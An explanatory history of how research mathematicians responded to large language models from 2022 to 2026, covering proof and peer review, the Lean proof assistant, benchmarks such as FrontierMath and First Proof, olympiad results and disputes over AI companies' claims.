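# How mathematicians have responded to large language models, 2022 to 2026

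## How mathematicians produced, checked and credited proofs before language models

A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to answer written prompts, including requests for proofs. In 2022 such models still failed at school algebra. By December 2026 they had settled famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. Professional mathematicians set tests for the models, argued over what the results were worth, and made demands of the companies behind them. They disagreed about most of this, and much of the disagreement concerns questions far older than the models: what a proof is for, who checks it and who gets the credit.

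### Theorems, proofs and counterexamples

When n is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the expression n² + n + 41 equals 43, 47, 53, 61 and 71. These numbers are all prime, meaning that each is divisible only by 1 and itself. A pupil who notices this might guess that the expression gives a prime for every positive whole number n. This guess is a conjecture, a precise claim that someone believes but nobody has proved. It holds for n = 1 to 39, but at n = 40 the expression equals 40 × 41 + 41, or 41 × 41, which is not prime. The number 40 is a counterexample, a single case that shows a general claim is false.

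A weaker claim, that the same expression always gives an odd number, is true. Trying values cannot establish this, because there are always more to try. But n² + n equals n × (n + 1), and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, so the product is even and adding 41 makes it odd. This argument covers every n, so it is a proof. A claim with a proof is called a theorem.

Research proofs work on the same principle but can run to hundreds of pages, even though mathematicians leave out steps that they expect a trained reader to fill in. The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen explains in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024) that they do this deliberately, because a proof with every step written out would be too long for anyone to take in. Errors can go unnoticed in the missing steps.

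### From idea to textbook

A mathematician with a new proof usually tries it out on colleagues first, then writes it up and posts it online as a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet assessed. Most preprints go to arXiv, a free server that opened in 1991, and many mathematicians get a daily alert of new papers in their area. The preprint puts a public date on the claim. The mathematician then submits the paper to a journal for refereeing, in which unpaid experts check it before the journal accepts it. Greiffenhagen (2023) found that editors at the top journals first ask a few senior people for a "quick opinion" on whether the result matters. They send only the papers that pass to someone who checks whether the mathematics is correct.

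Often only one referee checks a paper. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors and publishing staff, and the checking they described is less thorough than an outsider might suppose. Referees seldom read line by line. They focus on the steps where they know such arguments tend to fail, and they take the author's track record into account. They rarely find a definite mistake. More often they find a passage they cannot follow, and the author is usually able to fill in the missing argument. Greiffenhagen reports that when Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors in 2010, only half expected a referee to check every detail. The number theorist Andrew Granville adds in *Accepted proofs* (2023) that many referees ask for corrections and in the same report decline to see the corrected version. Editors know all this but still much prefer a refereed paper to an unrefereed preprint because, in one interviewee's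 words, refereeing "adds a bit of certainty".

Peer review worked well for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993. During refereeing, Nick Katz's questions exposed a gap, which Wiles needed a year and Richard Taylor's help to repair. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) compares this with two cases in which journal publication and acceptance by mathematicians did not go together. (Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist and the history is unrefereed, but these episodes are well documented.) Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about three-dimensional shapes, as three preprints in 2002 and 2003, but never sent them to a journal. Other teams wrote out the details, and the mathematical community accepted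 the result. Shinichi Mochizuki's own institute's journal published his claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory in 2021, but the community has not accepted it. Three years before publication, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had reported a gap that they thought no small change could close.

After a proof is accepted, mathematicians keep working on the theorem if it matters. They simplify its proof, find its most natural level of generality and connect it to neighbouring results, until it ends up in the textbooks. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes this as giving a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". This is the slowest part of the process, and Tao considers it the most valuable.

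### Being first

Most of the rewards, however, go to whoever proves a theorem first. That person usually gets the theorem named after them, the prize and the line on the CV that wins a job. Someone who later finds a clearer proof gets much less. If somebody else solves a doctoral student's problem first, the student may have to look for another one.

Mathematicians have long fought over priority. When Newton and Leibniz quarrelled over who had invented the calculus, the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1712, while Newton was its president. The committee found for Newton without asking Leibniz for an account. The European Mathematical Society now has a code of practice, cited in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026), that instructs mathematicians not to announce a new theorem publicly unless they can supply full details in a timely manner.

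The most prestigious honour is the Fields Medal, awarded every four years to between two and four mathematicians under the age of 40. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), a federation of national mathematical bodies, presents it at the International Congress of Mathematicians, most recently held in July 2026. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the public regards the medal as its equivalent. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven open questions, the Millennium Prize problems. Perelman, whose theorem answered one of the seven, turned down the Fields Medal in 2006 and the million dollars in 2010.

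### Thurston's argument about understanding

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought that the profession was counting the wrong thing. He explained why in a 1994 essay replying to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted mathematicians to label speculative work clearly and keep it apart from proved results. They had used some of Thurston's own work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) is a reminder that people who quote the essay often forget that Thurston was defending his mathematics as well as a philosophy.

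In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He rejects the question of how they prove theorems because it assumes that progress consists of theorems. He judges success by whether people can think more clearly, not by "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". One of his examples is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computation far too long to do by hand, and the proof was controversial. Thurston thought that people were unhappy because they still did not understand why the theorem was true, not because many of them doubted it.

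The best evidence in the essay comes from Thurston's own career. As a young man he worked on foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) and quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another to stay out because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the subject. He insists that plenty of interesting questions remained. He thought that his papers were too hard for newcomers to learn from, and that newcomers saw little credit left to win.

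In his next subject, three-dimensional spaces, he did the opposite. He sent explanatory notes to a mailing list of about 1,200 people, concentrated on teaching the background, and was slow to publish theorems he knew how to prove. Others found their own proofs, and the field flourished. He concluded that the "strong communal emphasis on theorem-credits" holds mathematics back, and compared the profession to a soccer team, where nobody judges a player only by goals. Two cases that he described and interpreted himself cannot establish a general rule, but they do show that a fast supply of correct theorems can leave fewer people working in a subject.

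In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn granted that Thurston had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but they thought he had steered the discussion away from the main issue, "truth in advertising" in published research and a written record of actual proofs. Thurston had said that he did not want a weaker standard of proof, so the two sides disagreed less about standards than about where reliability comes from. Thurston thought it came from people thinking critically about ideas, and hardly at all from formal checking. He pointed out that mathematical papers fall far short of the precision a computer program needs to run. He considered fully formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, though he expected software that would help with them before too many years had passed.

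### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its own language. Translating a statement and its proof into that language is called formalization. The proof assistant most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Its users share a library, Mathlib, of more than two million lines of code. Mitchell Taylor writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that Mathlib covers most of an undergraduate degree and a substantial part of graduate school.

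Lean's core is the kernel, a program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. It doesn't take into account the author's reputation or a claim that the step is obvious. Because the kernel is itself software and has had bugs, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes tools for rechecking a proof with several separate kernels.

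Before language models could help, formalizing a serious theorem took years. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reportedly said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of the computation. Hales had meanwhile started a project to establish the proof's correctness by formalizing all of it, which ran from 2003 to 2014. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalizing theorems nobody seriously doubts is valuable for a different reason, which is that people find better definitions and possible generalizations once they have a formal version to work with.

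The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement says what people think it says. Suppose somebody sets out to formalize the twin prime conjecture, which claims that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13 or 29 and 31. They write:

*For every number N there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2.*

A Lean file titled "Twin prime conjecture" might state that for every N there are primes p and q, both greater than N, that differ by at most 2. This statement is much weaker than the conjecture because it doesn't require p and q to be different. Any prime above N can be used for both, giving a difference of 0, so the statement is true as long as there is always a larger prime, which Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago. The mistake is easy to miss because two odd primes can never differ by 1, which makes "at most 2" seem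 harmless. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of the statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement matches the title, so somebody has to read the statement to find the mistake.

A mistake that makes a formal statement false does less harm than one that makes it too easy to prove. People who try to prove a false statement get stuck and look for the reason, but they can prove one that is too easy without noticing the mistake. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, contains a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false, and Lean's kernel will not accept any proof of it.

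Experts can also come close to making such mistakes. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how Loeffler announced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which says where the zeta function can equal zero. The function is undefined at 1, but under Lean's conventions it had an arbitrary value there, and the statement did not exclude that point. If the value had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false. Two other mathematicians noticed the danger in a discussion on Twitter. Loeffler and Stoll then calculated the value, which is about −0.98, so the statement was sound by luck.

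Lean also doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician and former journal editor, said in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that journals evaluate papers for both correctness and interest, while Lean will certify a fact as trivial as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### Why AI companies want mathematics

Automatic checking also draws AI developers to formal proofs. A company that wants its model to write better essays needs people or another fallible model to grade them, whereas the kernel can grade formal proofs at very little cost. The developer can have the model attempt a problem many times, use the kernel to find the attempts that work, train the model to produce more like them, and go on to the next problem. Computers can generate the problems as well. For questions with a numerical answer, a cruder check will do, with a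 program comparing the model's answer to the known one.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) called this "an effectively unlimited source of feedback" for training. It also pointed out that the strategy often rests on the assumption that a model which gets better at proving theorems will get better at reasoning in general.

The other attraction is publicity. It is hard to show that one chatbot gives better advice than another. A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems, is easier to announce, and a solution to a famous problem is easier still. Tao observes that the AI industry has a financial incentive to pursue such quotable achievements, and that mathematicians themselves had long used them as a proxy for everything else they cared about. Collas notes that anyone can check a company's proof without its permission, which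 no other science allows, and finds it ironic that the same property makes the mathematicians' own formal libraries valuable to the company as training material.

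## 2022 to 2025: from unreliable chatbots to useful assistants

Mathematicians began arguing about how AI would change their subject before language models could do much mathematics, and their main discussion in 2022 was about a hypothetical program. That year Google's PaLM, using a calculator, solved only 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems.

### Venkatesh's thought experiment

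Every year the Fields Institute in Toronto holds a symposium in honour of a recent Fields medallist. In 2022 it honoured Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who asked for a meeting about technology instead of the usual lectures. "We have enough math talks," he said, according to Skuse's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Venkatesh had already written an essay on the subject. In its opening, quoted in Woit's *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022), he imagines a program called ℵ(0), or aleph-zero, that teaches itself school and university mathematics and works through every exercise in a long series of graduate textbooks. The next morning mathematicians download copies and run them on their own computers. Venkatesh asked what would happen over the following decade.

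The essay was largely about which theorems mathematicians would still value. In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), Venkatesh later explained his view that mathematicians value a kind of problem less as it becomes easier. For example, finding the best solution to a problem, such as the largest or smallest value of a function, was once more central to pure mathematics. In the mid-20th century, computers turned much of that work into calculation, and it now belongs mostly to applied mathematics.

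Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, replied in a lecture at the Collège de France that a computer able to prove interesting theorems would have to make its own value judgements. He argued that these would reflect objective properties of the network of mathematical statements, as he thinks human judgements do. If so, people can't count on remaining the ones who choose what to prove. Peter Shor, a mathematician known for his work on quantum computing, wrote in a comment on Woit's post that the surest sign of good taste he could think of was a theorem from one field turning out to be exactly the tool another field needed. He wondered whether this would keep happening if computers chose the directions of research.

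Most mathematicians took little notice. Woit asked some of his colleagues what they thought, and the most common response was "why aren't they proving theorems instead of spending their time talking about this?" Those who did go to Toronto were enthusiastic. In Silicon Reckoner's *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*, Geordie Williamson, who had used neural networks in his own research, says that the technology industry tends to ask what will happen, while people at the meeting asked what mathematicians want to happen. Michael Harris, the number theorist who writes Silicon Reckoner, was more worried about teaching than research. He feared that if software took over teaching, universities would no longer need graduate teaching assistants or most of their faculty, and those jobs pay for research.

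The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI that year, wrote in another comment on Woit's post that the real models' answers sounded competent but contained beginners' errors. Even when a model produced a correct argument, he wrote, "in some sense it doesn't know it has". He thought nobody should be confident that this problem would still be there in ten years.

### The 2023 test of ChatGPT

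OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People posted many examples of its mathematics on social media, some impressive and some absurd, but nobody could tell from them how good it was overall. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test at the level of a mathematics degree and above. Its 709 prompts included exercises from textbooks for advanced undergraduates and new graduate students, proofs with a missing passage for the model to fill in, olympiad problems, integrals, a sample of school competition questions, and requests to state a definition or to name an object from its description.

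The researchers graded every answer by hand, from 1 for an answer that missed the question entirely to 5 for a perfect one. They considered 3.5 a reasonable pass mark. The model had one try at each prompt, with no follow-up questions. The project produced 1,636 ratings and took people with graduate training several hundred hours.

Two versions of ChatGPT from January 2023 both failed, averaging 3.20 and 3.29. The second did better on some prompts and worse on others, although OpenAI had advertised it as having better mathematical capabilities. GPT-4, which came out in March, averaged 4.15 on a subset of 170 prompts that the researchers had chosen to be as hard for ChatGPT as the full set. It passed on everything except the olympiad problems and one chapter of a graduate textbook in functional analysis. The researchers concluded that a student hoping to pass a graduate exam "would be better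 off copying from your average peer".

In one of the failures, the prompt asked for a proof that if two sets A and B are compact, so is A + B, the set of all sums of a point in A and a point in B. (In the plane, a compact set is one that includes its edges and does not run off to infinity.) ChatGPT replied that the statement was false in general and offered a counterexample. It took a horizontal line segment for A and a vertical one for B, correctly worked out that A + B is a solid square, and then stated that the square is not compact. But the square includes its edges and is finite in size, so it is compact. The answer was worthless despite its correct notation and calculation, and Frieder and colleagues gave it a 2. They also noticed that the models almost never expressed uncertainty, even when an answer was completely wrong.

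The models did best at looking things up. They could usually name a mathematical object from its description, and Frieder and colleagues recommended them as a kind of search engine for people who knew enough to spot a wrong answer. That recommendation held up, but their assessment of the models' graduate-level work was out of date after about two years. Pixton (2025) writes in *Large Language Models in Math* that by August 2025 models could solve most homework problems in algebraic geometry, a notoriously technical graduate subject.

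### Tao's forecast for 2026

Terence Tao, who had early access to GPT-4, was more hopeful than the test scores might suggest. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, an essay published in June 2023, he reported that the model handled vague instructions and messy text well (Tao, 2023). When he gave it the first few pages of a new preprint, it produced half a dozen questions that an expert might ask at a talk about the paper.

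Tao could normally "smell out" a hopeless argument from its style, because people who don't understand the mathematics usually write differently from people who do. He couldn't do this with GPT-4's proofs, and had to read them line by line to find out whether they had any substance. But even the nonsensical proofs often mentioned relevant concepts, and an expert could sometimes repair one into a correct and original argument.

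He then predicted that the AI of 2026 would be "a trustworthy co-author" for research mathematicians if people used it properly and combined it with tools such as proof assistants, internet search and algebra software. He also asked what journals would do when a graduate student with an AI system could produce an entry-level paper in less than a day.

Fifteen months later OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length in text before it answers. Tao tried it on several problems and compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", in a post that The Stack quoted. Earlier models had been closer to an incompetent one. On a question where a previous model had invented the details, o1 identified the right theorem and gave a satisfactory answer. On a hard problem in complex analysis, it reached a correct solution only after many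 hints. It did not come up with the key ideas itself, and it made some serious mistakes.

Tao's opinion rose considerably after that. In March 2026 he told a conference that AI was ready for "primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to *Terence Tao*, an article on OpenAI's website. OpenAI has an interest in promoting that message, but Tao was by then regularly using ChatGPT to write code and make images for his papers. The 2023 forecast was, if anything, too cautious about AI's ability, since by the end of 2026 models had done things that none of Tao's co-authors had managed. Its word "trustworthy" is harder to defend. In a February 2026 interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026), Tao complained that an AI system usually gives no good indication of how confident it is in an answer. Frieder and colleagues had made the same complaint three years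 earlier.

### The 2024 Bulletin and the argument about values

The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* gave most of its April and July 2024 issues to the questions Venkatesh had raised. The guest editors included Venkatesh, Harris and Andrew Granville. In *A Note from the Chief Editor*, Adem (2024) introduced the collection by pointing to a new Google DeepMind system that could solve olympiad geometry problems.

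The contributors had different concerns. Granville, in *Proof in the time of machines* (2023), thought people might one day use proof-checking programs as black boxes, and he asked how far this would increase their confidence in a result. Cheng, in *How Machines Can Make Mathematics More Congressive* (2024), was optimistic that technology could make mathematics more "congressive", her word for cooperative rather than competitive behaviour, without making mathematicians redundant. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, thought that reading mathematics takes more everyday common sense than people realize, which would make it hard to build an AI system that understands papers.

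*Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (Buzzard, 2024) gave the most detailed account of the models themselves. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, suggested asking a chatbot to prove that there are infinitely many primes. It would recite some version of Euclid's proof, which multiplies together all the primes on a list and adds 1 to get a number whose prime factors are not on the list. He then suggested asking for a proof that infinitely many primes end in 7, which is true but much harder to prove. The chatbot would multiply the primes on the list by each other and by 10, add 7, and confidently assert that the result must have a prime factor ending in 7 because the number itself ends in 7. But 27 ends in 7, and its only prime factor is 3. The chatbot might well try the same approach if asked to prove that infinitely many even numbers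 end in 7, although no even number does.

A first-year student might make the first of these mistakes, and would lose a mark or two for it in a school exam. Buzzard pointed out that a single false statement in a long research proof invalidates the whole proof. One remedy was to have models write their proofs in Lean, which would reject the false step. When he submitted the article in September 2023, he thought that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was "surely still at least a few years away", though it came less than two years later. He also considered machines proving deep conjectures by themselves to be science fiction.

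Buzzard was still sceptical when Skuse interviewed several of the contributors, some time after a DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard in the 2024 olympiad. He said that AI tools could do undergraduate mathematics, but that research mathematicians already had hundreds of undergraduates around them who could do that. He made fun of the hype that AI systems would "be getting PhDs in 2025 and proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026", and was "slightly sceptical" that the technology would keep working beyond some point. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI arrived in November 2026. Maia Fraser, another guest editor, who works in both mathematics and machine learning, had told Skuse that machines would probably be able to prove most of the things that pure mathematicians can. She called this an existential threat and said that people were "asleep at the wheel".

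The sceptics and the worried agreed about access to the technology, and Buzzard's complaints on this subject have held up better. DeepMind had described its silver-medal system in a blog post, with no research paper, and he found the secrecy extremely frustrating. The anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame connected this with the way mathematicians give credit: as long as credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first, and computing power helps people to be first, university departments will find it harder and harder to compete with large technology companies.

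Some of the mathematicians who spoke to Quanta Magazine in April 2025 had changed their minds about AI. Granville had recently doubted that it would soon matter for proving theorems, but he now said that the models "absolutely blow apart where I thought the limitations were" and that most of his colleagues had their heads in the sand. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had found that much of the work he considered difficult depended on memory, knowledge and combining known facts in standard ways, and only occasionally on a creative step. He concluded that a machine could do a lot of what he did.

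They differed on what would be lost. Mark Kisin of Harvard imagined mathematics departments becoming more like English departments, which mostly employ people who study literature rather than write it. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins found it hard to imagine anyone but humans setting the subject's direction. Granville worried about leaving the details to machines so that mathematicians could think about the bigger picture, because he said his own understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty". Litt also disliked the idea of not understanding the details, but thought he could get used to it. He mostly wanted to know what is true and why, and would happily learn a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a language model if it could explain one.

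Venkatesh went further than any of them in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*. He wrote that mechanical reasoning would change what mathematics is as well as how people do it, and that mathematicians would have to renegotiate this among themselves and with society.

### FrontierMath

Older benchmarks were becoming too easy, and many of their questions were already on the internet, so models could learn the answers during training. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred new problems that more than 60 mathematicians had written. A specialist would typically need hours or days to solve one. Epoch kept almost all the problems secret. Each problem had a definite answer that a program could check, and the writers had to choose problems whose answers were hard to guess.

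Epoch AI showed a selection of the problems to Fields medallists. Tao called them "extremely challenging" and thought that, without a real expert in the area, the only way to solve them in the near term would be to pair somebody like a graduate student in a related field with an AI system and algebra software. Gowers said the ones he saw were outside his area and he had no idea how to solve them. They seemed to him at a different level from olympiad problems. Epoch also interviewed Tao, Gowers, Richard Borcherds (a third Fields medallist) and the olympiad coach Evan Chen about whether and when AI could fully automate mathematical research.

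The best models had scored about 2% on FrontierMath before OpenAI announced o3 in December, with a score of 25.2%. Around the same time, a revised version of the FrontierMath paper included a line thanking OpenAI, and it emerged that the company had funded the benchmark. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that Epoch should have disclosed this, and that mathematicians deciding whether to write problems had a right to know how a company might use their work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post also said that the contributors had not known about OpenAI's role, and that most had believed only Epoch would use their problems.

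Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that Epoch had made a mistake, and explained that its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then reported that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions. OpenAI had the statements and solutions of all but 50, which Epoch held back for independent testing. *Thinking Machines* (2025) adds that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

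Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise, but Epoch's next scores were lower than many people expected. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives Epoch's ranking from September 2025, in which the newer GPT-5 came first with 24.83% and o3 was only fifth. OpenAI's 25.2% was therefore a poor guide to what mathematicians could expect from the product they could buy. The lower scores don't prove cheating, because scores also depend on the version of the model, the choice of problems and the computing allowed per attempt.

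A second doubt is that checking only the final answer does not test the reasoning that led to it. For example, a program that tries every value in turn will find that n = 40 is the first positive whole number for which n² + n + 41 is not prime, but the search does not explain why the pattern breaks there. FrontierMath was designed to rule out such shortcuts, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* argues that it remains unclear how far benchmarks of this kind test reasoning at all.

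People who worked with the models on these problems were still impressed. Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist, was one of about thirty researchers Epoch invited to its headquarters in May 2025. The models' accuracy was then between 10% and 30%, but He (2025), in *Mathematics*, recalls a consensus in the group that using them often felt like talking to an experienced colleague.

After that, scores rose quickly. Epoch had added a top tier of 50 problems, each designed as a short research project, and had suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that in a test run by Epoch, a system of cooperating AI agents solved 23 of the 48 that were not public. The developers never saw the problems, but they set no limit on how much computing the system could use, while most earlier entrants had a limit. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost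 everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts the best FrontierMath score in September 2026 at 94%. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of that year.

### Gold medals at the 2025 olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. Contestants must write full proofs, and they have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each.

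Tao warned against reading too much into such announcements. He wrote on the social network Mastodon that what an AI system can do varies enormously with the resources and help it gets and with how people report the results. He asked readers to imagine a human team whose students got several days for each problem instead of a few hours. The team leader might rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, let the six students work together, or give them hints about promising approaches. The leader might also submit only the best of the six solutions, and quietly withdraw the team if none was any good. A team that would not have won a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under these. Tao therefore declined to comment on any company's self-reported competition results unless the company had disclosed its methods beforehand.

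For DeepMind's silver medal at the 2024 Olympiad, people first translated the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025, the models from DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in English and kept to the students' time limit, so the improvement was far greater than the step from silver to gold suggests. Olympiad officials graded DeepMind's 2025 solutions, while former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded its solutions.

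Olympiad problems are also very different from research problems. They have short, known solutions and need no specialist knowledge. Models that had won gold could still be of little help to a mathematician with a research question.

### What mathematicians used models for in 2025

In March 2025 the mathematical physicist Michael Douglas told an audience at Harvard that the effect of AI on pure mathematics had been "mild so far". Douglas (2025), in *AI in math and physics*, guessed that many of his listeners had dabbled with it and that hardly any used it in their regular work. The popular uses he listed were modest: finding patterns in data, searching, writing code and brainstorming. In May Gowers (2025) gave a talk near Paris under the title *Why are LLMs not Better at Finding Proofs?*

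Aaron Pixton, an algebraic geometer at the University of Michigan, wrote in August that three years of experiments had taught him that models are useful where their output is easy to check. He often wants to work out concrete cases of a problem, which can take half an hour of dull programming. A model now does this programming for him, and he compares the results with small cases he has already done by hand. Diagrams are even easier to check, since he can see at once whether a label is in the wrong place.

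Only the latest models were useful for searching the literature. Pixton had reason to suspect that every connected network of points and lines has a natural family of polynomials, with as many members as there are ways to join up all the points without making a loop. An idea like this is hard to look up by keyword, because other authors may have used different words for it. GPT-5 suggested a few papers that contained exactly what he wanted. He still had to read them, because the model's summaries of papers often had details wrong.

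He found the models close to useless for proofs. An experienced reader can usually guess where a human's proof is likely to contain errors, but any line of a model's proof may be wrong. In one example, the model split a problem about a whole number n into two cases, n odd and n even. Partway through the even case it wrote "Since n/2 is odd", which is true for 6 and 10 but not for 4 or 8, so the proof skipped half of the even numbers. In his experience, the models often made unjustified assumptions like this, which made hard problems look trivial. He had seen mathematicians post model-written proofs that impressed them but turned out to be bogus, and he suspected that most people are worse at checking such proofs than they think.

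He also found that models used only standard techniques and never seemed to produce an idea specific to the problem. He advised extreme caution when using them to learn an unfamiliar subject. On topics he knew well, the first answer was usually good, but after one or two follow-up questions the model would mix up definitions and make false claims with complete confidence.

Gowers had a better experience later that year. While trying to prove a result, he noticed a statement that looked true and would help him. He asked GPT-5 for a proof and got one in about 20 seconds. It relied on a lemma, a small auxiliary result, that he had never heard of. He was sure he would have found a proof himself eventually, but guessed it would have taken about an hour. He wrote on Twitter that mathematicians seemed to have entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up their research but they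 are still needed.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Pixton had said it might be reasonable to ask a model for a proof when you suspect that standard methods will work, and many small results in research papers are of this type. Gowers's statement was one of them. It lay slightly outside his main areas, where an assistant with broad knowledge of the literature helps most, and the proof was short enough for him to check. The accounts differ on how long this situation would last. Pixton described the limits of the models available then and made no forecast, while Gowers's use of the word "brief" implied that AI would soon manage without people like him.

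### The ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left a very large number of unsolved problems. Some are famous and very hard, and others have had almost no attention since he wrote them down. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects them and records which have been solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, said on Twitter that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on another 11. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he personally did not know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found such papers by searching the literature. Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing”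 Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, wrote that ChatGPT seemed only to have copied other people's work.

That slightly undervalues what the model did. Bloom follows these problems more closely than almost anyone, but he hadn't known about the papers. The model found them through the kind of search that Pixton had praised two months earlier, and this saved mathematicians from working on questions that others had already answered. Weil mistakenly treated a label on a website as evidence that no solution existed. Anyone who claims that a model has solved an open problem has to rule out an earlier solution, which can be harder than checking the proof when the question is obscure and decades old.

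The difficulty remained in 2026, when models began to solve Erdős problems that really were open. Bloom helped choose the questions for a later Epoch benchmark made up entirely of unsolved problems. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, he says that all the problems are at least reasonably difficult and interest at least some mathematicians, and that one cannot realistically hope for more because mathematicians' tastes differ widely.

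## February to October 2026: tests designed by mathematicians

Bloom could correct OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems because he maintains the list they came from. Most announcements give outsiders much less to check. Tao, who had made a similar point in 2025 about olympiad results, complained in August 2026 that public evidence about AI and mathematics suffers from severe reporting bias. People announce successes but not failures, and often leave out how many attempts were made, how much human help and computing were used, and any closely related earlier work.

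These omissions matter because an announcement of five solutions can look the same whether the model tried five problems or a thousand. When OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in October 2026, it did disclose that the model had tried about 4,000, a success rate of roughly 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%, and that OpenAI supplied the prompts for only ten of the new results.

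The existing benchmarks had other weaknesses. FrontierMath checked only final answers, and most of the others used contest questions. The Erdős episode had also shown that a model might answer correctly by finding someone else's proof. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) proposed avoiding this by using questions that mathematicians had answered in their own research but had not yet put on the internet.

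### The first batch of First Proof

The First Proof team consisted of eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer. In early February 2026 they published ten questions from fields as far apart as number theory and numerical computing. No member supplied more than one. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less, and most were lemmas from larger projects whose main results the team thought were beyond the models. The team posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February. Until then anyone could try the questions with any AI system. (In baking, the first proof is the stage when the whole batch of dough ferments before the baker shapes it into loaves.)

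The questions were not completely secret, because the team had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models, partly to find out whether answers already existed. They switched off the setting that lets the companies train on conversations, but Google kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. In these trials, each model had one attempt at each question, and the best public systems struggled with many of the questions.

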